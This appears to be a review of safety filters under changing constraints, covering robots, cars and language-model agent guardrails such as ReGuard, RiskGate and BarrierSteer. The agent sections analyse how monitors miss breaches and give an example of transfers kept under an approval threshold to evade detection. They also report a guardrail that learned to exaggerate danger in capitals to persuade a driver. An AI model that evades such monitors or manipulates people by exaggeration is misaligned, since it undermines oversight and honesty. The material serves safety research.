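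Cautious updating keeps safe states from becoming unsafe when the revision comes only from better measurement. For example, if the operator first knows that the agent deletes between 6 and 12 records per step, planning for 6 gives a kernel of 58 records. If measurements narrow the range to between 8 and 11, the kernel grows to 64. As long as each new range lies inside the old one, the kernel never shrinks. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses nested sets of possible models, so a policy that was safe for every model at the start remains available after every update. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) starts from a known safe set, runs only policies that are safe under every model not yet ruled out, and proves that exploration up to a chosen tolerance ends within a bounded time.

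Nesting works because the true value doesn't change. If the deletion service later slows to 5 records per step, the true kernel's limit is 55 records, but the range from 8 to 11 has already excluded the correct rate. An agent with 60 records then has a certificate that looks valid, but it can't comply. New measurements near 5 would eventually contradict the old range and at least show that something has changed.

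A stored fallback is a plan that the agent has already checked and keeps until it has checked a better one. If an update leaves the agent without any approved action, the agent can continue with the fallback. This protects against a planner that fails to find a solution, and against new estimates that are merely noisier than the old ones. It doesn't help if the fallback breaks the new limit.

Margins are cruder but cover more cases, because they work whether the forecast was mistaken or the regulator changed course. An agent that expects the final limit to be off by up to 10 records can stay 10 records inside its kernel, starting with at most 60 instead of 70. But the margin must cover the sum of all revisions that may arrive before the agent can respond, and some kernels have no room for a margin because an arbitrarily small error empties them.

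| Remedy | Protects against | Fails under drift when | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious updates | Revisions from better measurement | Old data have ruled out the new truth | The permitted set starts small and grows slowly |
| Stored fallback | Updates that leave no approved action | The fallback breaks a new limit | The agent must stay where the fallback works |
| Margin | Errors and drift up to a chosen size | Changes add up to more than the margin | Capacity the agent can't use |

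Sometimes an agent has no approved action only because it knows too little. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) lets the controller gather data in that situation. The proof bounds the number of measurements needed before the filter again has a permissible action at every state in the safe set, and shows that the system collects at least that many before it can leave that set. More measurements won't help the record-holding agent with 55 records and a kernel of 50, because it already knows its situation.

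### Conformal prediction under drift

To choose a margin, an operator needs to know roughly how wrong the estimates are. *Conformal prediction*, developed by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, uses past errors to bound the next one without a model of how errors arise. Suppose an agent expects to delete 10 records per step and has logged how far this estimate fell short on each of 99 earlier steps. Suppose also that the 90th smallest shortfall is 2 records. If the next shortfall is *exchangeable* with the logged ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 values is equally likely, then it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The next shortfall is therefore at most 2 records with probability at least 90%. With n logged errors and a permitted miss rate α, the bound is the logged error whose rank, counting from the smallest, is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Engineers can calibrate a learned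 constraint in the same way, as in the robot system AnySafe.

The agent can now plan on deleting 8 records per step, which gives a kernel of 64. But the 90% applies to a single step and the plan takes three, so the chance that all three shortfalls stay within the bound may be as low as 70%. To get 90% for the whole plan, the operator should calibrate on complete three-step runs. The 90% is also an average over situations. If a fifth of days are busy, the bound could hold on every quiet day, fail on half the busy ones and still hold 90% of the time.

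Drift breaks exchangeability because recent errors no longer resemble old ones. If the deletion service slows a little at every step, each new shortfall is larger than all the logged ones, and the bound fails every time, no matter how long the log is. The agent can also break exchangeability itself by relying on the bound to run closer to its limits, where it meets situations that the log hardly covers.

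Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a correction in 2021 that adjusts the miss rate as the agent goes along:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + η(α − eₜ)

Here α is the target miss rate, αₜ is the rate the method uses at step t, eₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and η sets the speed of adjustment. The bound becomes more generous after a miss and slightly tighter after a success. The guarantee follows from adding up the updates, since the total change in αₜ equals η times the sum of the terms α − eₜ. Once αₜ reaches zero, the method allows for any shortfall and can't miss, and once it reaches one, the method allows for none and always misses, so αₜ never goes more than η outside the range from zero to one. Over T steps, the actual miss rate is therefore within (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + η)/(ηT) of the target.

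This holds for any sequence of errors, even one that an opponent chooses. With a target of 10%, the same starting rate and η = 0.05, the agent will have between 81 and 119 misses in 1,000 steps. The guarantee doesn't limit which steps they fall on, so they may all come when the agent is at the edge of its kernel and can't tolerate even one. The guarantee can also hold when the bounds are useless. Three misses in a row at the start push αₜ below zero, and the agent then has to allow for deleting nothing at all.

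### Bounds on total violation

Online learning under changing constraints makes a similar trade in terms of size. Suppose an agent decides each morning how much to spend, up to D dollars, and learns only in the evening what the day's cap was. After every overspend it lowers the next day's spending by η dollars, stopping at zero. Let x* be an amount that is within every cap. An overspend of v on some day means that the agent was at least v above x*, so the cut reduces its squared distance from x* by at least 2ηv − η². Since that squared distance was at most D² to begin with, the total overspend over T days is at most D²/(2η) + ηT/2. Choosing η = D/√T makes this

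total overspend ≤ D√T

For D = 100 and 10,000 days, the bound is 10,000 dollars, or an average of one dollar a day. The average tends to zero as the period grows, however the caps change. But the agent may still overspend by the full 100 dollars on a single day.

This agent only ever cuts its spending, so it is safe but not very useful. Abhishek Sinha and Rahul Vaze proved in 2024 that an algorithm can also pursue a changing reward. Its total violation and the reward it loses relative to the best fixed action that satisfies every constraint both grow at most on the order of √T, with an extra logarithmic factor for the violation. The result requires that at least one such action exist. Unlike viability theory, it also assumes that the previous day's choice doesn't limit the current one. The record-holding agent can't immediately drop from 90 records to 40 when it learns the new limit, so its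 excess depends on its state at that time.

A bound on total violation resembles a restoration cost and suits the same constraints. If a provider charges by the gigabyte for storage above the quota, the operator cares about the total and can accept an occasional large excess. If the provider deletes the account at the first excess, only the probability that no violation ever occurs matters. The operator then needs the discriminating kernel, or the stochastic kernel with a stated horizon, and has to accept the loss of capacity that comes with either.

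## Experiments with robots and vehicles

In most experiments with robots and vehicles, engineers choose the constraint first and then build a filter for it, so these experiments provide little evidence about drift. In a few recent experiments, the constraint changes after the filter is built because a user picks a new one, the car meets a different road, or an obstacle appears or moves.

Many of these filters use a neural network to approximate the safety value function. The network takes the state as input and can also take a description of the constraint. An operator can then change the constraint by changing that description, without computing a new kernel.

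### A picture as the constraint

Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, built a filter that lets the user specify the constraint with a picture of an outcome to avoid, such as chocolates lying in the wrong part of a table. The filter works from camera images, so nobody has to write equations of motion. It relies on a *world model* with two parts, both learned from recordings of the robot. An encoder compresses each image into a list of numbers, the latent state z, and a prediction network estimates the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action. A program can try out courses of action without moving the robot by applying the prediction network repeatedly.

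Earlier filters of this kind used a yes-or-no classifier for one type of failure. AnySafe instead measures how similar the current situation is to the user's picture. Raw latent states turned out to be a poor basis for this comparison, so a small extra network, the projector, extracts the features that matter for failure. Agrawal and colleagues trained it on pairs of images for which they knew how far apart the car or the objects really were. If p(z) is the projector's output and z_c is the latent state of the picture, the constraint margin is

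ℓ(z; z_c) = −sim(p(z), p(z_c))

where sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. A state counts as a failure if its margin is at most a threshold δ.

The threshold determines how close an image must be to a known failure to count as a failure itself. Agrawal and colleagues set it by conformal prediction, using pairs of images that a person would regard as the same failure. If new pairs are exchangeable with these, a new pair of this kind counts as a failure with probability at least 1 − α. A smaller α makes the forbidden region larger.

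The value function V(z; z_c) comes from the discounted Bellman equation with ℓ as the margin. During training, the program draws images at random from the world model's data and treats each as the constraint, so a single network learns values for many constraints. When the robot runs, the filter predicts the next latent state under the proposed action and allows the action if V is above δ at that state. Otherwise, it substitutes the action of a learned fallback policy.

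A user can also change δ without retraining. Agrawal and colleagues prove that subtracting δ from every margin subtracts δ from V, provided that the program solves the Bellman equation exactly. Their program, a reinforcement learner, solves it only approximately, so the conformal guarantee covers the similarity measure but not V, which the filter checks.

They measured the resulting errors on a simulated car with three state variables, whose true kernel they computed on a grid. The car moves at a constant 1 m/s, turns at up to 1.25 radians per second and must stay at least 0.5 metres from a point. They tested AnySafe with 50 different constraint images, but tested each single-constraint filter only on the constraint it was trained for. They also ran each fallback policy from 250 states inside the true kernel.

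| Filter | Unsafe states classified as safe | Runs that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|
| One constraint, true position known | 3.0% | 96.0% |
| Any constraint, true position known | 5.0% | 98.8% |
| One constraint, images only | 4.1% | 90.8% |
| AnySafe (any constraint, images only) | 8.2% | 92.4% |
| AnySafe without the projector | 48.0% | 83.6% |

(The middle column treats safe states as the "positives", which is the only reading that fits the reported precision and recall.)

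AnySafe failed in 19 of the 250 runs, and the image-based filter built for a single constraint failed in 23, so the ability to change constraints did little harm to safety. Working from images did more harm, because the flexible filter that was given the true position failed in only 3 runs. A filter with an exact value function would have failed in none, since every run started inside the kernel.

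Agrawal and colleagues also calibrated the threshold for required distances of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres. The closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres, respectively. They report that these averages exceed the required distances by more than 0.1 metres, but the margins are only 0.07 to 0.08 metres. Some individual runs may also have come closer than the required distance, since these figures are averages.

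The hardware test used a Franka robot arm that swept small objects across a table with a brush. The team recorded 30 sweeps towards forbidden places, each with its own constraint picture, and replayed the commands through the filter. With AnySafe, the objects were within the threshold distance of the forbidden place less than 2% of the time. The comparison system had three filters, each trained for one region of the table, and used the one whose region best matched the picture, but its success rate was lower. When the team chose a forbidden place between two of the regions, AnySafe detected the danger and none of the three filters did.

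AnySafe lets a user switch freely among constraints whose images resemble those in the world model's training data, but a new kind of constraint requires new training. AnySafe also needs a wide variety of training images. When Agrawal and colleagues trained the simulated car's filter on nine typical images instead of the full set, the share of unsafe states that it classified as safe rose from 8.2% to 22.1%.

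### One value function for many roads

*Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar value function, trained for a car at the limit of its grip. The state has eight variables: position along the track, distance from the centre line, heading, speed, yaw rate, sideslip, steering angle and drive force. The constraint is that the car's centre of gravity must stay between the track's edges.

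Besides the state, the network receives a *context*: the shape of the next 254 metres of track, the friction coefficient μ between tyres and road, and the strength of the disturbances to guard against. The kernel depends on track shape, which changes the constraint set, and on friction, which changes the dynamics by limiting how hard the tyres can push the car sideways or slow it down. Training covered μ from 0.4, a slippery road, to 2.0.

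The filter compares 129 possible controls at each step. It keeps those that satisfy a discrete-time barrier condition on V and applies the one closest to the driver's command. If none qualifies, a learned recovery policy takes over.

Sahin and colleagues trained the network on 27 racing circuits and tested it in simulation on 11 others. The car's controller was deliberately poor and left the track in every run without a filter. With the filter, the car stayed on the track in all 30 runs at each of six friction values. They also trained a separate value function for each test track. The general filter's intervention rate was within 1.2 percentage points of the track-specific filters' rate, and the car's average speed was within 0.09 m/s. At μ = 0.92, for example, the general filter intervened in 74.2% of steps and the car averaged 13.07 m/s, compared with 74.1% and 13.16 m/s for the track-specific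 filters.

A filter trained only for μ = 0.92 failed in every run at 0.4 and 0.6, and in 43% to 53% of runs at 1.2 and above, so the context input clearly matters. But 30 runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of almost 10% at the 95% confidence level, so they don't prove safety.

### When the filter assumes the wrong friction

In those tests, the general filter always received the true friction value. On a real road, someone has to estimate it, so Sahin and colleagues simulated all 81 combinations of nine true and nine assumed values between 0.52 and 1.32, with 30 runs each.

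| True friction | Assumed friction | Runs that left the track |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.92 | 0% |
| 0.92 | 0.72 (too low) | 40% |
| 0.92 | 1.12 (too high) | 43% |
| 0.92 | 0.62 or 1.22 | About 90% |
| 0.72 | 0.52 (too low) | 17% |
| 0.72 | 0.92 (too high) | 73% |

The filter tolerated friction errors of about 0.10 in either direction, after which failures rose steeply. Overestimating friction is dangerous because the filter then intervenes too rarely and too late, as if the car could turn and brake better than it can. On a slippery road, this was a far worse mistake than underestimating friction.

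More surprisingly, underestimating friction also fails, so assuming the worst value of a parameter does not always provide a safety margin. If the record-holding agent underestimates how fast it deletes, it only starts earlier than necessary, but the effect of a steering command depends on the road. A likely explanation is that steering suited to slippery tyres turns the car more sharply than the filter predicts when the tyres grip well. The car may still be inside its true kernel, but the filter has the wrong regulation map and picks a control that takes the car out.

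Sahin and colleagues also tried a cautious version that uses the lowest value of V over a 10% band around the assumed friction. It had no failures and was up to 8% slower on the unseen tracks. The band was centred on the true friction in these runs, so they show how much the margin slows the vehicle but not how large an error in the assumed friction it can tolerate. A non-negative V at every friction value in the band also doesn't guarantee safety, because each value then has some safe control but there may be no single control that is safe for all of them.

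### A full-scale car at the limit of grip

The hardware tests used an electric passenger car on a closed skidpad, a paved area for testing how cars handle. A professional driver tried to leave the marked corridor while the filter ran on board. The car reached 20.8 m/s, and its 99th-percentile acceleration was 0.99 g. The filter changed 84% of the driver's commands and often reversed the steering near the edge of the learned kernel. The car's centre of gravity stayed inside the corridor in every session.

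In a separate test, an automatic controller drove laps on an oval track and a bean-shaped one. Sahin and colleagues compared a filter trained on a set of tracks that included these two, one trained only on other tracks, and one adapted to the site. Average lap times on the oval differed by at most 3.1%, and the filter trained only on other tracks was neither the fastest nor the slowest. Training on other tracks therefore caused little loss of speed on the real car as well.

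All sessions took place on dry pavement with an estimated friction of 0.92. To test the effect of wrong assumptions, the team set the filter's assumed friction to 0.80, 0.85, 0.92 and 1.00, and the car stayed in the corridor each time. The simulations predict the first failures outside this range, at 0.72 and 1.12, which the team did not try on the car.

The team also found that the car's measured acceleration differed from the filter model's prediction by as much as 3.2 m/s², about a third of g, in the direction that carried the most load in corners. The filter still kept the car in the corridor, which is encouraging, but a guarantee derived from the model would not have applied to this car. The constraint also covers only the centre of gravity, so the wheels on one side can cross the line without violating it.

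Sahin and colleagues call their value function an "uncertified certificate". Statistical methods can bound the errors of a learned value function, but usually for only one set of dynamics and one constraint. Extending these bounds to a continuous range of roads and friction values takes more work, which Sahin and colleagues leave to others. AnySafe is also uncertified, because its guarantee does not extend beyond the similarity measure.

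### A constraint that stays fixed inside the look-ahead

Neither system was built for a constraint that moves. Sahin and colleagues add the context c to the state and let it evolve by the rule

(z, c) → (f(z, u, d; c), c)

so the context is the same at every step of the 12-second look-ahead. In AnySafe's Bellman equation, the same picture z_c likewise applies now and at every later step. A positive value means that a safe course exists if the constraint never changes again. Each network has learned many frozen-time kernels and selects one according to its input.

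Giving the filter a new picture at every step doesn't correct this. AnySafe's simulated car can't stop, and its tightest turn has a radius of 1/1.25 = 0.8 metres. If it heads straight for the centre of a forbidden circle of radius 0.5 metres, it can avoid the circle by turning as late as √(1.3² − 0.8²) = 1.02 metres from the centre. If the circle moves towards the car at 0.5 m/s, the car has to start turning 1.41 metres from its centre. At 1.2 metres, even an exact version of the filter would classify the car as safe, although it can no longer avoid the moving circle.

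The same problem arises if friction changes along the road. At 20 m/s, a car needs about 22 metres to stop on dry road (μ = 0.92) and 28 metres on wet road (μ = 0.72). If it reaches a wet patch 25 metres from a barrier, a filter that receives the new friction value at that moment will correctly compute that the car can't stop in time. The value has to reach the filter earlier, while the car can still slow down on dry road.

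The track shape is a partial exception, because the corridor bends and narrows as the car advances and the value function accounts for this. But the corridor is fixed in space, so the constraint depends on the car's position, not on time.

The remedy is again to treat changes in the constraint, here in c, as bounded moves by an opponent. The network already takes c as an input, so it would need a different training target but no extra dimensions. The filter would then intervene more, but no experiment has yet measured how much more.

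### Updating the kernel during a run

Another approach is to recompute the value function while the robot moves. Tonkens and Herbert had refined barrier functions only before deployment. In *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly*, Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues (2026) run the refinement while the robot operates, adding new obstacles or disturbances as the robot detects them. Their method starts from the previous value function because solving from scratch was too slow in simulation and led to collisions.

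They tested it against a version that kept refining but received no news about changes.

| Change during the run | Robot | With updates | Without updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A block falls across the path | Wheeled robot | Reached the goal | Collided |
| A hidden obstacle comes into view | Quadcopter | 10 of 10 runs safe | 0 of 10 |
| A fan blows across a narrow passage | Quadcopter | 9 of 10 runs safe | 0 of 10 |

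The fallen-block result was consistent over five trials. The tests show that a filter can fail every time if it receives no information about a change. However, the sensing was idealised. A motion-capture system tracked the robots, and the team simulated the robots' obstacle and wind sensors and had measured the range of the fan's wind beforehand.

All three changes are single events followed by a stable situation, and Tonkens and colleagues say their method is mainly for such "piecewise stationary environments". The controller acted 50 times a second, but the value function was updated only two to five times a second and took up to two seconds to settle after the hidden obstacle appeared. In that time, the controller could make about 100 decisions using a value function whose safe set might still include lost states.

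The work also corrects a weakness in the earlier method, whose intermediate results could mark new unsafe states as safe. When conditions become stricter, the new version first lets the safe region only shrink until it stops changing, and then lets it grow. The number of unsafe states wrongly marked as safe falls with each round. Tonkens and colleagues stress that this doesn't keep the robot safe if the change has made its current state unsafe.

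Faster computation shortens the delay. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, use a workstation graphics card to solve a three-dimensional pursuit problem 112 times a second and a four-dimensional one 61 times a second, the latter on a grid of about a million points (31 per dimension). They compute each solution from scratch, so errors in an old value function can't carry over to the new one. The approach doesn't extend to the eight-variable car, because a grid with 31 points per dimension would then have about 850 billion points. Faster computation also doesn't remove the frozen-time error.

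*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) requires the robot's state at each update to lie in the safe set computed from the new information. The quadcopter passed the hidden-obstacle test because it could still avoid the obstacle when the obstacle came into view. That ability depends on speed and sensor range as much as on the filter. It may still not be enough, because a robot may be able to avoid the new obstacle or the old ones but not both.

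### Surroundings that move

*Reactive Robot-Centric Safety for Autonomous Navigation in Constrained and Dynamic Environments* (Sankaranarayanan, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tests a barrier filter on Spot, a four-legged robot, as it inspects an underground corridor. Each point that the robot's laser scanner detects within 3.5 metres has to stay outside an ellipse around the robot's body. The filter combines these conditions, often more than 800, into one smooth barrier function. During the run, someone pushed a chair towards the robot and later opened a door in its way. The barrier value dropped each time, and the filter steered the robot away without a collision.

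In another run, the robot's estimate of its own position jumped by more than 100 metres, and its controller steered it towards a wall. The barrier value briefly became negative before the filter restored it, so in this report's terms the robot left its constraint set and then returned to it. It didn't hit the wall because the ellipse is larger than the robot.

The barrier function depends on time only because the ellipse turns with the robot. The derivation assumes that obstacles stand still. In a simplified calculation, if h is the distance to the chair minus the required clearance, the team's gain of 2 makes the robot retreat at a speed of at least −2h when h is negative. If the chair approaches at 0.5 m/s, the robot matches its speed only once h has fallen to −0.25 m, when the chair is 25 centimetres inside the clearance zone. Adding a term for the chair's motion would remove this error.

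Such a filter can work well if the obstacles are slow and the robot can change its velocity almost instantly, because the kernel is then nearly the same as the constraint set. The success with the chair and the door is therefore weak evidence that the filter would work for systems with long delays, such as a fast car or an agent that waits days for an approval.

Other experiments used moving obstacles. In *Geometry-Aware Predictive Safety Filters on Humanoids* (2025), a four-legged robot and a humanoid avoided an incoming ball by stepping aside and turning their narrow side towards it, and the safety value stayed positive throughout. *Real-Time Spatiotemporal Tubes for Dynamic Unsafe Sets* (2025) describes a wheeled robot that navigated around two moving obstacles.

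*Residual Neural Terminal Constraint for MPC-based Collision Avoidance in Dynamic Environments* (Derajić, Bouzidi et al., 2025) comes closest to testing a kernel for a moving constraint. A wheeled robot plans a short path, carries out the first step and then plans again. Each path must end in a state from which the robot can still avoid the obstacles as they keep moving. To identify these states, a neural network uses a sequence of predicted obstacle maps to estimate a value function whose constraint set moves during the look-ahead period.

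To compute the value, the program takes the distance to the nearest obstacle and subtracts a non-negative correction estimated by the network. However wrong the correction is, the result never marks the space a predicted obstacle occupies as safe. It can still mark as safe a state from which a collision is inevitable, so this value function is uncertified too.

The team compared the planner with three established methods in simulation, using the same 100 random arrangements of moving obstacles for each, and also tested it on a real robot. Its success rate was up to 30% higher than that of the best of the three. The advantage was greatest when the planned path was short, which makes sense because the planner then relies mostly on the value function to account for what happens later.

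The predictions assume that every obstacle keeps its present velocity. In the terms used for the record-holding agent, the robot guesses its schedule from current trends. If a pedestrian turns or speeds up, the robot replaces the schedule after its next observation, and it is safe only if its state also lies in the new kernel.

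## Tests and designs for language-model agents

A robot's filter can use equations of motion or a simulator that resembles the robot. A language-model agent runs in a loop. The model writes a request to use a tool, and a surrounding program carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads next. Nobody has equations for this loop. Most guardrails for such agents check one step at a time. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) warns that a guardrail without look-ahead may detect an unsafe outcome only once the agent is committed to it. The six-state computing agent had this problem when it signed an order it couldn't afford.

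### A guardrail trained on consequences

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) presents a guardrail called ReGuard. Its monitor predicts whether the agent can still avoid a violation after a proposed action. If the monitor predicts that it can't, a fallback policy replaces the action.

The monitor and the fallback policy both come from one small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. A language model gives a score to every token (a word or piece of a word) it might write next. Pandya and colleagues retrained the model so that the score estimates the worst future constraint margin. If the score of a proposed action is zero or negative, the monitor rejects the action, and the fallback policy picks the action with the highest score. The training uses the discounted Bellman equation for safety, with a discount factor of 0.99. The constraint margin comes from a simulated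 world, so the model learns from the consequences of what it writes. Training took 66 to 150 hours on one graphics card, depending on the task.

In the first of three simulated tasks, a car moves at constant speed past two obstacles, and the model chooses to steer left, steer right or go straight. The model receives only a written description of distances and angles. The car has to reach the far end of the road, so the guardrail learns a capture basin rather than a kernel.

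| Guardrail steering the car | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the car's true position | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on a language model's verdict on each action | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no training for the task | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, no training for the task | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Even the guardrail with the true position failed in 13.2% of runs, so some starting positions were probably outside the capture basin. ReGuard came fairly close to that guardrail's performance using text alone. The comparison with general-purpose models is less informative. GPT-5 had little room to reason, and GPT-4o judged almost every safe action unsafe and almost every unsafe action safe. Reversing its verdicts would have made it a nearly perfect monitor, which suggests a problem with the prompt or the scoring.

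ReGuard's monitor flagged only 56% of the actions after which ReGuard's fallback policy failed. The monitor was good at judging whether some course of action could still save the car, but it overestimated the fallback policy's ability to find one.

Pandya and colleagues also used ReGuard as a filter for three other language models that were driving. They compared it with a version of LlamaGuard, an existing guardrail, that they had trained to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation whenever it detected danger, an option a moving car doesn't have. Adding a fallback policy barely helped, even when that policy drove almost as well on its own as the best guardrail. LlamaGuard looked only one step ahead, so it handed over control too late for any fallback to work.

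In the third task, ReGuard could only advise a human driver simulated by another language model. The prompt already contained the correct steering direction, so the task tested persuasion, not judgement. With ReGuard's advice, the share of successful runs rose from 44.9% to 64.2% for an ordinary driver and from 26.4% to 41.6% for one who ignored advice that didn't sound urgent. The guardrail learned to stress danger and write in capitals. Its margin measured only distance from obstacles and road edges, so the safety objective didn't penalise exaggeration.

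### The shopping cart

The second task is the closest to an ordinary software agent's work. A shopping cart is over its 50-dollar budget, and the agent can remove at most five items before checkout. In terms of recoverability, the agent must be able to satisfy the constraint again by a deadline. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, while the untrained version of ReGuard's model succeeded with five.

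Pandya and colleagues describe one cart in full, and it shows where the boundary of the capture basin lies. The cart holds seven items, priced at $14.47, $16.99, $23.95, $34.00, $68.50, $101.99 and $209.99. The agent must end with two items that together cost no more than $50, and four pairs qualify. An unguarded Llama model first removed the items at $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. The cheapest remaining pair then cost $50.99, so the agent could no longer comply, although it had two removals left. It checked out at $118.98.

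ReGuard and GPT-4o ended with the same $40.94 cart but removed items in different orders. GPT-4o removed the most expensive items first, which kept the cheap pairs available until the end. ReGuard removed the cheapest item first, which left only one acceptable pair. The order made no difference under a fixed budget. If the user had cut the budget to $40 after the first removal, GPT-4o could still have complied, but ReGuard could not.

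The experiments didn't test this, because no constraint changed during any of the three tasks. The obstacles didn't move, and the budget was always 50 dollars. Pandya and colleagues list the "fixed safety specification" as a limitation. An operator could easily change the budget in the prompt, but ReGuard's training never required it to respond to a different number.

### The Agent Viability Framework

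Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, apply Aubin's theory to agents by name. Their Agent Viability Framework, and a program called RiskGate that implements it, monitor an agent's behaviour over many operations. The state is

θ = ⟨p_tx, p_tools, δ_bias, σ_stab, KL_tx, KL_tools, τ⟩

The first two entries are the recent mixes of transaction outcomes and tool calls. KL_tx and KL_tools measure how far each mix has moved from a reference mix, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two mixes are identical. δ_bias measures differences in how often the system blocks each group of customers, σ_stab measures the instability of the program that learns the alarm thresholds, and τ stands for those thresholds.

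The three constraints require behavioural drift, the gap between groups, and instability to stay below their thresholds. Each has a margin of the form (threshold − measured value)/threshold. The margin is 1 when the measured value is zero and negative after a breach. For drift, the framework takes the smaller of the margins for transactions and tools. The *viability index* is a weighted average of the three margins, each limited to the range from −1 to 1:

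VI = 0.5 d_drift + 0.3 d_fairness + 0.2 d_stability

To predict when the agent will leave the viable region, the framework fits a straight line with slope b through the last 50 values of the index, VI. If b is negative, the predicted time left is t* = −VI/b.

A component called the autopilot responds to trouble by lowering thresholds or, as a last resort, stopping the agent. It can never raise a threshold. Marín and Chaudhary present these options as a regulation map in Aubin's sense:

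R(θ) = { u′ : u′ ≤ current thresholds } ∪ { STOP }

### What the theorem guarantees

The proof that the viability kernel under this map is never empty counts every state in which the agent has been stopped as acceptable. The autopilot can always stop the agent, so it can always reach an acceptable state. The same argument works for any agent with an off switch, however badly the agent behaves, so the theorem doesn't show which working states are recoverable. The proof also assumes that stopping is safe, which is wrong for an agent that is halfway through replacing an access key.

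Marín and Chaudhary call the theorem "deliberately weak" and say that it doesn't show the agent can stay viable without being stopped. For that they assume a condition of the form ν ≥ Cβ, where ν is the fastest rate at which the autopilot can tighten thresholds, β is the fastest growth of unobserved risk, and C is a constant that they don't determine. This resembles the comparison of control speed with drift speed for moving constraints. But each threshold has a floor, and if tightening doesn't bring the risk down before the thresholds reach their floors, the autopilot has to stop the agent however fast it can act.

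### An average can hide a breach

An agent is viable only if all three margins are positive, but the index takes their weighted average. With margins of 1, 1 and −0.5, the index is 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.7, which looks healthy although the stability constraint is broken. The index counts any margin below −1 as −1, so even the worst fairness failure can't bring the index below 0.4 if the other margins are 1. The safety value function avoids this problem by using the smallest margin.

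The averaging also makes the predicted exit time too late. In one of Marín and Chaudhary's worked examples, an agent that screens loan applications gradually blocks more applicants from a minority group. At operation 300 the margins are 0.960 for drift, 0.376 for fairness and 0.833 for stability, and only the fairness margin is falling appreciably. The index is 0.760 and falls by 0.000624 per operation, so the framework predicts another 1,219 operations before exit. The fairness constraint breaks after about 181 more operations, at about operation 481.

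The estimate can overestimate the time left, which is dangerous in an early warning, although Marín and Chaudhary call it conservative. They acknowledge the gap but point out that the framework separately classifies the agent by its worst margin. They also suggest predicting an exit time for each constraint. This would work well in the loan example, where the fairness margin of 0.376 falls by 0.00208 per operation and would reach zero after about 181 operations.

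However, the autopilot's viability triggers are currently an index below 0.3, a short predicted exit time, and an actual breach. In the example, the breach would occur before either of the other two. The autopilot intervenes at operation 300 only because of a separate limit on the gap between groups.

The example also gives the autopilot information that a real one would have to estimate. The autopilot acts on the assumed true gap, which is 15.6 percentage points at operation 300, although the minority group has made only about 36 applications by then. The comparison test uses cumulative counts, which lag behind the true gap. In the example, this test detects the bias at operation 408, when the gap in those counts is 10.6 points. The framework's own alert rule requires a gap of more than 25 points, so there would be no alert. The claimed lead of 108 operations therefore compares a response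 to the assumed true gap with a response to cumulative counts.

Even a correct exit time wouldn't establish whether the agent is in the kernel, because it is extrapolated from the agent's present course, while kernel membership depends on the best course still available.

### When tightening moves the limit towards the agent

Suppose an agent's drift measure is steady at 0.05 and its threshold is 0.085, so its margin is 0.41. If the autopilot lowers the threshold to 0.06, the margin falls to 0.17. At 0.045 the agent is in breach, though its behaviour hasn't changed. Tightening can help only indirectly, by blocking more unusual actions so that later behaviour returns to the reference mix. If that doesn't happen, the breach triggers further tightening until the autopilot stops the agent.

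Marín and Chaudhary recognise that the exit-time estimate can't distinguish real drift from the effect of tightening, but they accept this because the error makes the system more cautious. They also accept that only a person, not the autopilot, can undo an excessive restriction. This is defensible for fund transfers, where a blocked payment costs less than a fraudulent one. But the program that learns the thresholds receives a reward of −2 for a false alarm and −1 for a missed anomaly, which favours looser thresholds, even though the paper describes this as the cautious setting.

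A second worked example shows that the state, θ, leaves out money already committed. An attacker sends five transfers of 4,800 dollars each to one destination, all below the 5,000-dollar limit for extra approval. The viability index barely moves from 0.913, because a few transfers hardly change the mix of tool calls. A separate rule about sequences of transfers blocks the fifth, after 19,200 dollars have gone, though as written it should have matched at the third. Marín and Chaudhary say the index isn't meant to detect such patterns. But whether an agent can stay within a budget depends on how much it has already committed.

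The paper states that it includes no quantitative evaluation. It reports no measured detection rates, false alarms or comparisons with other systems, and both worked examples use equations with assumed numbers. It compares the framework with published studies of agent failures, but only by argument. The framework is therefore a design for a monitor, and the claims about how well it works are untested.

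### Barrier functions and reachability inside the model

Other researchers apply control theory to the text a model generates. *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) works with the hidden state h, the list of numbers that represents the text so far at one layer of the model. It trains a classifier b to be positive for safe hidden states and negative for unsafe ones, and uses b as a control barrier function. At each token, the program makes the smallest change to the hidden state's movement u that satisfies the barrier inequality.

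The correction substantially reduced the number of successful attacks in tests with four model families and ten kinds of attack. It has a closed formula, which made it 58 to 79 times faster than the closest earlier method. An operator can also combine separately trained classifiers, and so could add a constraint without retraining the model.

The guarantee depends on a very simple model of the dynamics, ḣ = u, which assumes that the program can move the hidden state in any direction at any speed. Such a system has no momentum, so its kernel is the whole constraint set and look-ahead is unnecessary. In a real language model, the next hidden state also depends on the chosen token and all the preceding text. Tran and colleagues use ḣ = u only for a single step and make their guarantee conditional on the classifier having learned the intended property.

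In the training data, every token of an unsafe response is labeled unsafe, even those in a harmless opening. The classifier therefore learns something about where a response is heading, but it may reject states from which the model could still have written something safe.

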